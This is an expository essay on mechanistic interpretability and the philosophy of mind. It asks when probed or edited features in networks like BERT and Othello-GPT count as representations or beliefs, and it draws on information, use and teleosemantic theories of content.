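# When Internal Features of Neural Networks Count as Representations or Beliefs

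## What researchers find inside a neural network

An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, as a mark on a map stands for a town. Philosophers and psychologists explain much of human and animal behaviour by such states, especially beliefs, which represent the world as being a certain way. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, have borrowed this vocabulary. When they find a pattern inside a network that its predictions depend on, they report that the network "represents" the grammar of a sentence or "knows" which city a landmark is in. Their field is called interpretability, and the branch that tries to work out how a network's inner parts produce its outputs is called mechanistic interpretability.

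People disagree about whether the borrowed terms "representation" and "belief" fit what researchers find inside a neural network. A network may need a certain internal structure to do its job even if that structure is not about anything, or is about something the network does not in any sense believe. Sorting out such cases takes some philosophy and a fair idea of what the researchers measure.

### Layers, activations and the next word

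A neural network turns numbers into other numbers in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over a huge number of examples to reduce the network's errors. Because engineers don't set the weights by hand, they can print out every number in the finished network without knowing what any of them is for.

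A language model is a neural network that predicts text. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain the process to users of a browser tool that makes such models accessible to non-experts. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (one version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" into four), and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. A stack of layers then refines each vector, partly through attention, which lets the vector at one position incorporate information from earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. To produce a longer text, the program chooses a token, appends it to the input, and runs the network again.

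An activation has hundreds or thousands of entries. In the base version of BERT, a much-studied language model, it has 768. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry. A direction in that space specifies how much each entry increases or decreases relative to the others. Much of what interpretability researchers report consists of claims about directions.

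### Reading an activation and editing it

Some techniques read a network's internal state and leave it alone, while others alter the state and measure what happens to the output. The usual reading tool is a probe, a small separate model that researchers train to recover some property of the input from the activation. To build a probe for grammatical number, they run many sentences through the network, store the activations, label each one by whether the sentence has a singular or a plural subject, and fit a vector of weights w and a constant b so that the sum

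w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

comes out above zero for plural subjects and below zero for singular ones. Here h is the activation. Since w is itself a vector, the probe picks out a direction, and the further h lies along it, the more strongly the probe reads "plural".

In an intervention, researchers change an activation partway through a run and let the remaining layers compute from the changed values. They can add or subtract a multiple of a direction. They can also replace the activation with one from another run, which is called activation patching. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes "Rome" to "Paris", then that activation was enough to produce the change in that setting.

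Suppose a network has only two entries per activation, and that after "The keys by the door" the activation is h = (4, 2). A probe with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1 gives a reading of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 3, which is above zero and so indicates "plural". Suppose also that the network's remaining layers reduce to the formula m = 0.5h₁ + h₂ − 1, where the margin m is the score for "are" minus the score for "is". Here m = 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. If "are" and "is" are the only possible next words, the standard conversion 1/(1 + e^(−m)) gives "are" a probability of about 95%.

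Subtracting 6w from the activation moves h six units back along the probe's direction, because w has length 1, to (4 − 3.6, 2 − 4.8) = (0.4, −2.8). The reading becomes 0.24 − 2.24 − 1 = −3, which means "singular". The margin becomes 0.2 − 2.8 − 1 = −3.6, the probability of "are" drops below 3%, and the network continues with "The keys by the door is". Subtracting 3w instead would bring the reading to zero and the probability of "are" to 43%.

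The same probe could be just as accurate on a network that doesn't use the information the probe reads. If the activations are the same but the margin is m = 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂, the margin is 3.2 − 1.2 = 2 before the edit and 0.32 + 1.68 = 2 after it. The edit flips the probe's reading from "plural" to "singular" but leaves the probability of "are" at 88%, which shows that this network doesn't use position along w to choose the verb. Position along w may still go with plural subjects because, in ordinary text, it tends to rise and fall with the quantity that does drive the verb, so the probe's accuracy alone can't show whether the network uses it.

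Real networks supply cases of both kinds. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, ran the full-sized experiment on BERT, which fills in a missing word instead of continuing a text. Their sentences had the form "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". They trained a probe for the number of the subject, took its weight vector as a direction u₁, erased that direction, trained another probe on what was left, and so on up to eight directions. The edit was

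h̃ = h − α Σ (h·uⱼ)uⱼ

where each uⱼ has length 1. Setting α to 1 wipes out whatever the activation has along those directions, setting it to 2 puts the mirror image in its place, and a larger value pushes further to the opposite side. With α at 5, and with edits at every word position in layer 8, BERT went from choosing the correct verb 91.7% of the time to choosing the wrong one 84.6% of the time. When Hao and Linzen edited only the subject's own position in that layer, accuracy fell no lower than 57.5%, so the relevant state lay across several positions. They also checked that they had not simply broken the model. The same edit on words other than nouns and verbs did no harm to BERT's predictions of those words, whereas an edit along eight random directions raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, about fifty-fold.

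The effect also occurs in models other than BERT. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) found that each of six other language models has a single direction in its later layers that governs subject-verb agreement. Flipping this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. But in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found that only some of the patterns that appear on plural nouns in Pythia-70M, a small open model, affect the verb when altered.

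### Two senses of "feature"

Researchers use the word "features" both for patterns they find inside a network and for the things those patterns correspond to. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in a 2024 essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* In a well-known paper, Chris Olah and colleagues write that features "are connected by weights", which places them inside the network, but they also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. In a later paper, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly reserve the word for things like the colour red, but sometimes call directions and neurons features as well.

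Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, the condition it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends this distinction to the field. In the agreement experiments, the vehicle, if the state is a representation at all, is the activation's position along a certain direction at a certain layer, and the natural candidate for its content is that the subject is plural. Subtracting the vehicle doesn't change the subject of the sentence, which still contains "keys" after the edit in the made-up network. Whether the edited state now misrepresents that sentence depends on what determines the state's content, and the subtraction alone doesn't settle that.

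The simplest usage is "feature" for the pattern in the activations and "property" for what researchers match it with. Researchers can ask about a representation's content, such as whether an image classifier represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. They can also ask about its vehicle, such as whether the classifier uses one unit or a direction across many units. A good answer to one question can leave the other unanswered.

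### Neurons, directions and dictionary elements

Researchers have not settled which parts of a network are the vehicles of representation. The obvious candidate is the neuron, a single unit within a layer that outputs one number. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the usual reason for considering other candidates: many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. A common example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network that has more properties to track than it has neurons stores them along overlapping directions. If this explanation is right, the proper unit is the direction.

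Researchers find such directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few dozen entries from a very large dictionary of directions. Solinsky and Pakhomov used this method on Pythia-70M. When they removed the dictionary entries for "plural" from a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs. Removing the entries for "singular" had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the absence of a mark. Solinsky and Pakhomov concede that people must still judge whether a dictionary has captured the network's own units.

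In late 2026 several researchers returned to the case for interpreting individual neurons. Cammarata's October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in one open language model have one main function (a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles). On this account, much of the apparent jumble comes from neurons extending to related patterns, as with one that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done in Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts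 at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons promotes the word "John" both for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel and for one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, although its effect on the output is consistent.

inneratom-ai (2026) is not persuaded, and in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* counted how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the count rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, so even if each neuron is readable, there are many to read. Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the running vector to which all the layers add their results, but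 not in the neurons.

The camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to that running total. The network's own weights therefore give every neuron a direction. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true way to divide a network into parts, and think the best way may depend on what the researcher wants to explain or control. The choice matters little for grammatical number, since edits along probe directions and edits to dictionary elements both change the verb. It matters more where no edit has yet worked, because the supposed vehicle may be an artifact of the researcher's tool.

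### Four claims about an internal state

Let p be the claim that the subject of the current sentence is plural. A state correlates with p if it tends to occur when p is true and not otherwise. A successful probe establishes only this correlation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that if researchers can use the activations at some layer to predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request, they may say that refusal is decodable there, but not yet that the model represents it there.

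Roughly, a state represents p if it carries the information that p and later processing relies on that information. Interventions are important evidence because they can test whether later processing does rely on it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), which reviews several of the experiments on number agreement, concludes that they "go a long way towards establishing" that language models represent syntactic features.

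The claims a mechanism presupposes are of a different sort, because no state in the network needs to have them as its content. For example, the mechanism that picks the verb succeeds only if English verbs agree with their subjects and not, say, with the nearest noun, so it presupposes that rule. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by a Google DeepMind researcher, allows for the possibility that a network follows a rule without having any feature for it. An ordinary probe could not look for such a feature here, because the rule holds in every English sentence, which leaves no contrasting cases for any of the mechanism's states to correlate with.

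A belief that p belongs to a whole system, which takes p to be true. The state that makes BERT more likely to predict "are" may well represent a plural subject. But the claim that BERT believes the subject is plural is also about how that state affects the rest of what BERT does, and an experiment that changes BERT's choice of one verb tests very little of that.

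## Representation: carrying information and being used

Millière and Buckner report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that philosophers who want to explain representation in scientific terms have largely settled on two conditions. The information condition requires a vehicle to vary reliably with what it represents. The use condition requires later processing to rely on the information the vehicle carries, so that altering the vehicle changes the system's behaviour in a way that makes sense given its content. For BERT's number state, the information condition concerns the tendency of plural subjects to produce the state, and the use condition concerns the state's effect on later processing, where it makes "are" more likely than "is".

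Information here is a quantity with an exact definition. The entropy of a property Z, written H(Z), measures in bits how uncertain the value of Z is. The mutual information between Z and an activation h is the amount by which knowing h reduces that uncertainty:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows h. If half the sentences in a sample have plural subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit. Activations that settle the question carry 1 bit about number, and activations that are independent of number carry none.

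Carrying information isn't enough for representation, because almost everything carries information about something. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A driver uses only the information about the streets. In a neural network, the equivalent of the information about the ink is a property that a probe can decode but no later layer uses.

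Making a difference to behaviour isn't enough either. Everything between a network's input and output can do that, so this test would make every intermediate number a representation. In Hao and Linzen's control experiment, editing BERT's activations along eight random directions wrecked its predictions, but nobody would conclude that those directions stood for anything. A representation must affect behaviour because of the information it carries. Someone who mops up spilled milk with the map of Toronto uses an object that carries information about streets, but doesn't use the information.

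### Harding's three criteria and Yetman's four

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these ideas into tests that researchers can run on a language model. She divides the network at some layer. The part before the division turns an input s into an activation h(s), and the part after it turns the activation into an output. D is the task, meaning a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is, and h(D) is the whole pattern of activations for those inputs. The pattern represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

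- Information: h(D) bears information about Z.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform D.
- Misrepresentation: an individual activation h(s) could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for the input s.

Harding starts from the whole pattern because a single activation, like a single flag signal, is informative only to someone who can decode it. A probe is one way to decode activations. Its average cross-entropy loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so the mutual information must be at least H(Z) minus the loss. If subjects are singular and plural equally often and a probe's loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number.

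The misrepresentation criterion is meant to help explain mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the mistake to an internal state that marks "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if the state can misrepresent a word. Harding presents the three criteria as building blocks that different theories of representation will spell out differently, rather than as a definition.

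Yetman gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for representation, but doesn't say whether they are necessary. An internal state R of a system represents z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables the system's robust z-related behaviour, and R is a causal part of the mechanism that produces that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it, including changes that could happen but never do.

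The two accounts agree on most points but differ over tasks. On Harding's account, a pattern of activations represents number relative to some task, such as choosing verbs in a particular set of sentences. Yetman objects that this explains too little. A driver's map of Toronto should help explain how the driver gets from any point in the city to any other, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Similarly, a state that represents the number of a subject should affect more than the verb, such as whether a later pronoun is "it" or "they". But Yetman accepts that robustness depends on the task and the environment. For example, BERT relied partly on shared words to classify whether one sentence follows from another, which works on common test sets and fails on others. In practice, then, the two accounts disagree about how many tasks researchers must test before they can say that a state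 represents something without specifying a task.

Yetman and Harding also differ over error. Yetman leaves misrepresentation out, arguing that accuracy by itself explains neither success nor failure. A driver who reads an accurate map with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, while a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else works for a driver who stays on the highways. These examples show that an explanation must also mention how the system uses the representation, but not that something could be a representation without being able to be wrong, which is all that Harding's criterion rules out. The highway map is still wrong about the side streets, even if the driver never finds out. Millière and Buckner side with Harding, because the capacity for error separates a representation from a mere link in a causal chain. They add that a theory must say what a state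 is supposed to indicate before anyone can call it wrong, and that most theories do this by appealing to the evolution or learning that shaped the state.

### Testing for grammatical number

A procedure for subject-verb agreement, which Millière and Buckner also use as their main example, combines Harding's tests. It has four parts: a probe, a control, an erasure and a targeted correction.

Researchers start by testing a probe for grammatical number on new sentences. A powerful probe may work out something that the network could not, so its success doesn't show that the network could extract the same information. Harding therefore favours linear probes, and the smallest that will work.

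A simple probe can miss information that is there, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the information is missing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Suppose a network stores two independent yes-or-no properties in one number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each f is 1 if the property is present and 0 if not. A decoder that reads a positive h as the first property and a negative h as the second goes wrong only when both are present, because they cancel out. If each property occurs in 5% of inputs, this decoder accounts for about 95% of the variation in each one. The best linear decoder accounts for exactly half, however rare the properties are.

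The control checks that an edit changes information about number and little else. Harding considers the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", for which BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If an edit meant to remove number makes the two verbs about equally likely, it may instead have scrambled the information about which noun goes with which verb. To rule this out, researchers train probes for other properties and check that the edit barely changes their readings. They can't do this for every property, so they concentrate on those that could plausibly explain the behaviour, keep the edit small and compare it with random edits of the same size. Where two properties nearly always occur together, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

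To erase number, researchers edit the activation until the probe can no longer distinguish singular from plural. Since the network might extract number differently from any one probe, no plausible probe should be able to recover it after the edit. Hao and Linzen approximated this with their series of probes. The edit must also worsen the output by disrupting subject-verb agreement. If a singular subject originally gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, a shift to 50% each suggests that the network was using number. A shift to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were" doesn't, even if the past tense is a worse answer, because the verb still agrees with its subject. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which Lasri and colleagues erased number from a model's activations and directly impaired its subject-verb agreement.

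The targeted correction is applied to cases the network gets wrong. In the earlier made-up network with two entries per activation, the probe reading is 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ − 1 and the margin in favour of "are" is 0.5h₁ + h₂ − 1. Suppose that "The key to the cabinets" produces the activation (2, 1). The probe reading is 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1, which means "plural", and the margin is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which gives "are" a probability of 73%. Both are wrong, because "key" is singular. Subtracting twice the probe's direction changes the activation to (0.8, −0.6). The probe reading falls to −1, which means "singular", and the margin falls to −1.2. This lowers the probability of "are" to 23%, so the network now chooses "is".

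If the edit left other information unchanged, correcting the verb this way is good evidence that the network produced the wrong one because its state encoded the wrong number for the subject. Breaking a correct answer would be weaker evidence, since there are far more ways to damage a network than to repair a particular mistake. If the probe had read "singular" from the start, the mistake would have to have another cause.

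### Othello-GPT

Grammatical number has only two values, but a well-known series of experiments applied the same methods to the state of an entire Othello board. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 grid that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current board, which depends on every move so far.

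Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer language model, to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square a player can move to, and its input contained no board, colours or rules. They trained one version on games from a collection of about 140,000 played by human experts, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time for the first version, 0.01% for the second and 93.29% for an untrained copy.

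The network had so much training data that it might have memorised games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another version without any game that opened at square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. When tested on the full range of games, this version predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so memorised move sequences can't explain its success.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations of the version trained on random games. Linear probes did badly. Non-linear probes, which were themselves small neural networks, did very well on the trained network and badly on an untrained one, so their accuracy came at least partly from what the network had learned.

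Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. They replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is, and a linear probe then recovered the board state almost perfectly. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so no single weighted sum of owner and turn can express a disc's colour.

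| How the board is read | Squares misread, best layer |
|---|---|
| Always guessing "empty" | 47% |
| Linear probe for colour, untrained network | 26.7% |
| Linear probe for colour, trained network | 20.4% |
| Non-linear probe for colour, untrained network | 25.4% |
| Non-linear probe for colour, trained network | 1.7% |
| Linear probe for "mine" or "yours", trained network | 0.4% |

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited one square at a time by adjusting the latest activation in small steps until the probe's output was, say, a black disc where the real game had a white one. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited information and can undo the change. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted every illegal move included and every legal move missed. Over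 1,000 test cases, the network's predictions for the edited board averaged 2.68 errors without the edit to its activations and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that could never arise in a real game, editing cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by simply adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. Changing the owner of a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and removing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

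These results meet Harding's first two criteria about as clearly as any in the field. They also bear on the third, since an edited activation is wrong about the actual game and the network then predicts moves that suit the edited board. But the researchers introduced that error, and a targeted correction would have to start from one of the network's own illegal moves, which are rare.

### One board or many local rules

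Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the complete board did. This complicates the account that the model works out the board and then works out which moves are legal. Late in a game, most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to find them. The model's representation of the board still affected its predictions, since editing it in the second half of the game reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

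Further research complicated this picture. Millière and Buckner report that Othello-GPT seems to have learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that usually give the right answer when the network adds up their effects. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these rules, which earlier researchers had traced to a single neuron. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, the neuron shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

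The neuron's rule differs from the rules of Othello because it ignores colour. In the game, a disc played on A4 captures the discs on B4 and C4 only if both belong to the opponent and one of the mover's own discs lies further along the line, with only opposing discs in between. The neuron's rule is usually right but must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to compensate for its errors.

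Singh and colleagues then looked for a rule for each neuron by training a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict how active the neuron would be. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a move legal, such as an empty square next to an opposing disc with a friendly disc beyond it.

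To test whether the network relied on these neurons, the researchers switched off the ones for one pattern. They then compared positions where that pattern made a move legal with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. Outside the central 4×4 area, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. The neurons do roughly what the trees predict, but the network evidently has other ways of finding the same moves. Singh and colleagues also cite Maar's 2025 work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one turn to the next and don't follow compact rules.

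None of this undermines the claim that Othello-GPT represents the state of individual squares. Probes can read those states, and editing them changes the predicted moves to match. The pattern-detecting neurons help explain how the network uses the information, since each responds to a combination of squares. Whether the network represents a square's state doesn't depend on how it works that state out, just as a map made from rough rules of thumb can still represent a town.

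This evidence weakens the claim that Othello-GPT has a single coherent model of the board. Millière and Buckner distinguish a minimal world model, whose internal structure mirrors its domain and guides behaviour, from a more demanding kind that also respects the constraints governing the domain as a whole. Othello-GPT is a good candidate for the minimal kind but a doubtful one for the more demanding kind. Even its success with impossible boards fits the view that it relies on local rules. A rule that checks three squares works just as well when legal play could never have produced the arrangement of the other 61, so this success doesn't show that the network keeps track of which boards are possible. There is also no evidence that it uses its representation of the board to try out future moves, which some cognitive scientists expect of a world model.

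### Six levels of claim

"Othello-GPT represents the board" can thus mean several things, and different experiments support different ones. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The table applies these levels to the evidence on Othello-GPT.

| Level | Requirement | Evidence for Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder beats a guess made without the activations | Yes, even in an untrained copy |
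| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers the property to a stated accuracy | Yes, for linear probes |
| 3. Identification | Researchers can recover the feature directions themselves from samples of activations | Untested by probes that learned from labelled boards |
| 4. Functional substitution | The network behaves the same with a reconstruction in place of its activations | Partial: accuracy stayed high when trees replaced the rule-like neurons |
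| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Strong, from edits to squares and from switching off neurons |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of changes that nobody used to build it | Partial: the rules predict the direction of effects but leave much unexplained |

Shi and colleagues call the lowest level "representation", meaning only that the activations carry some trace of the property. This standard is very easy to meet. Even in an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, a linear probe misread only 26.7% of squares, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty", because random weights preserve some information about the moves. In Harding and Yetman's stricter sense, a claim of representation needs level 2 evidence for the information condition and level 5 evidence for the use condition. Hao and Linzen provide both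 for BERT's state for grammatical number, the first with probes and the second with edits.

Meeting one level does not guarantee meeting the levels below it. Researchers may be able to decode a property (level 2) without knowing which directions the network uses (level 3). This difficulty applies to Solinsky and Pakhomov's dictionary of number features. A substitute may also preserve a network's outputs (level 4) but fail level 6 because it computes them differently. The simple account that Othello-GPT first works out the board and then the legal moves is a level 6 claim. The late-game results count against it as a complete account, although the edits behind the level 5 claim still work in the late game.

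None of the six levels requires a state to be capable of error. A feature could pass at every level, and it could still be unclear what would make it wrong about the board or the subject of a sentence.

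## Content: what a feature is about and how it can be wrong

Smoke carries information about fire but can't be mistaken about it. A map that puts a town on the wrong side of a river is mistaken because it is supposed to show where the town is. A theory of content has to explain what could give a state inside a network a similar standard of correctness.

Probes and interventions don't supply that standard. Millière and Buckner count fixing a wrong verb with a targeted edit to an internal state as evidence of misrepresentation only once a theory has specified what that state was supposed to indicate.

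### Flies, bees and misleading nouns

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the central difficulty the disjunction problem. In Millière and Buckner's example, flies usually cause a certain neural state in a frog, but bees sometimes cause it too. Suppose the state makes the frog snap. We would normally say that the state represents flies and that the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a bee. But if the state represents whatever causes it, its content is "fly or bee", and it is correct in both cases. The state could then never be wrong, because anything that causes it would be part of its content.

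Causes also come in chains. When someone sees a dog, light reflects off the dog and forms an image on the retina, which then leads to a brain state. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that causation alone doesn't explain why the brain state is about the dog rather than the light or the image.

Features in neural networks raise the same problem. Imagine 1,000 sentences, half of them with plural subjects. A feature is active for all 500 of those, and also for the 50 singular-subject sentences in which a plural noun comes just before the verb, as in "The key to the cabinets". The feature's activity provides about 0.76 bits of information about whether the subject is plural. It provides more, about 0.99 bits, about whether the sentence has either a plural subject or a misleading plural noun before the verb, because it matches this disjunction perfectly.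 If mutual information alone determined content, the feature would represent the disjunction and would never be wrong.

Switching the feature off changes the verb in both kinds of sentence, so the experiment doesn't by itself favour either content. "Are" is correct only for plural subjects, which is a good reason to prefer the simpler content, but that reason concerns what the network is supposed to do. Williams and colleagues cite a related argument by Harding that iterative nullspace projection, the kind of repeated erasure Hao and Linzen used on BERT, can't separate the content researchers have in mind from a confounding one.

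Fodor's solution was to look at which causal links depend on which. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain it with zebras and mules painted to look like them. Both can cause someone to think "zebra", but painted mules do so only because zebras do, whereas zebras would have that effect even if nobody had painted a mule. The thought is therefore about zebras. It is less clear that this works for the number feature. The feature may respond to plural subjects only because it responds to plural nouns near the verb, which are usually subjects. Fodor's test would then make the feature about nearby plural nouns rather than plural subjects.

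### What evolution or learning selected

Teleosemantics, the most influential answer to the disjunction problem, holds that a state's content depends on its function. Hearts make noise as well as pumping blood, but their function is to pump blood, because pumping blood kept animals with hearts alive. Likewise, if a neural state helped the frog's ancestors survive by indicating flies, its function is to indicate flies. When a bee triggers that state, the state misrepresents the bee as a fly, however often this happens.

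Versions of the theory differ over which histories can give a state its content. In Ruth Millikan's classic version, as Landau and Keren report, a state has its content because creatures of that kind evolved to use it to guide successful behaviour. Fred Dretske gave learning a larger role. In Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, he held that a state represents that p if it carries the information that p at the end of the learning period associated with it. After that period, the state can occur when p is false, and it is then in error. Nicholas Shea's more recent version also counts learning from feedback and other processes that stabilise successful behaviour.

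Teleosemantics gives a sensible account of what the number feature represents. During training, the feature's activity reduced errors on sentences with plural subjects and increased them on sentences with openings like "The key to the cabinets". Training kept the feature because it helped with plural subjects, despite the errors it caused elsewhere, so its function is to indicate plural subjects.

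Selection doesn't always single out one content, though. Small, dark, moving objects trigger a perceptual state in toads. Goldstein and Levinstein report Karen Neander's view that the state represents small, dark, moving objects, because it helped toads catch flies by responding to such objects. Someone else could say that it represents flies, because catching flies kept toads alive. Both views accept the same evolutionary history, but if an experimenter drags a dark pellet past the toad, the state is accurate on Neander's view and wrong on the other.

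When two properties went together in a network's training data, it can be unclear which one a feature represents. Williams and colleagues ask what would make a representation about cats and not about cat-shaped things. If nearly every cat-shaped thing in the training pictures was a cat, a state that tracked the shape would have reduced errors about as much as one that tracked the animal. Researchers can check the training pictures for exceptions, such as toy cats labeled "toy", and see whether the state helped or hindered the network on those pictures. If there were no exceptions, the way training selected the state may not fully settle its content.

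### Swampman and functions without a history

Donald Davidson's Swampman is a well-known objection to theories that make content depend on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by accident assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. Swampman's brain works exactly as the person's does, but neither evolution nor learning shaped it. On classical teleosemantics, none of Swampman's states is about anything, so Swampman doesn't represent a branch even when ducking to avoid it.

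Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts part of this result. A new Swampman has no settled contents, but it begins to acquire them as it deals with its surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. On this view, the missing history is a temporary problem, and content doesn't require biological evolution.

The reply is harder to accept for a neural network. Suppose a disk fault happened to produce exactly BERT's weights. The accidental network would choose the same verbs as BERT, and probes and interventions would give the same results on both. On Shea's view, running the accidental network wouldn't give its states content as long as its weights stayed fixed, because it wouldn't be learning from its successes and failures. Interpretability researchers could therefore examine every activation in both networks and still not discover that only BERT's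 states have content.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, avoids this result by grounding functions in present use rather than in a thing's history, as "etiological" functions are. It proposes "deployment functions". An AI system has the deployment function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a part of the system has the function of doing whatever it does to contribute. The people involved don't need to know that the part exists. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually long in seawater because minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans wanted durable concrete and didn't know about the minerals, but on this account the minerals still had the function of forming those structures.

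If people use BERT to fill in missing words, and its number state helps by carrying information about the subject, then carrying that information is the state's function. The state misrepresents when it fails to carry that information. The accidental BERT acquires the same functions as soon as people put it to the same use. The proposal also suits interpretability researchers, who usually want to explain why a system fails at the job people now give it, regardless of what training rewarded.

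On this view, however, the same activation could misrepresent something when one company uses a model to answer factual questions, but not when another company uses the same model to write fiction. Content would also depend partly on the intentions of people outside the network, even if those people never interpret any particular state. This will not satisfy philosophers who want to know whether a network's states could be about the world independently of human purposes.

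### Training as selection

If history does fix content, the next issue is whether training is the right kind of history. Training repeatedly changes each weight w by a rule such as

w_new = w − η ∂L/∂w

where the loss L measures the network's errors and η is a small positive number. The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as w increases, so each step moves the weight in the direction that reduces errors. Weights that produce a number state persist because the state helps the network predict verbs.

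Goldstein and Levinstein compare this to natural selection, which preserves traits that increase fitness. They concede that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, but argue that the difference doesn't matter because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. That seems right for the number state, which exists because it helped with prediction, regardless of how the variations arose.

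It is harder to tell what training selects for. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Butlin doubts that next-token prediction can give a network's states the function of tracking the world outside language. In this kind of training, a prediction is correct if it matches the text, so if a web page wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is the correct next word. A state that tracks what people write therefore seems to help prediction more than one that tracks the facts.

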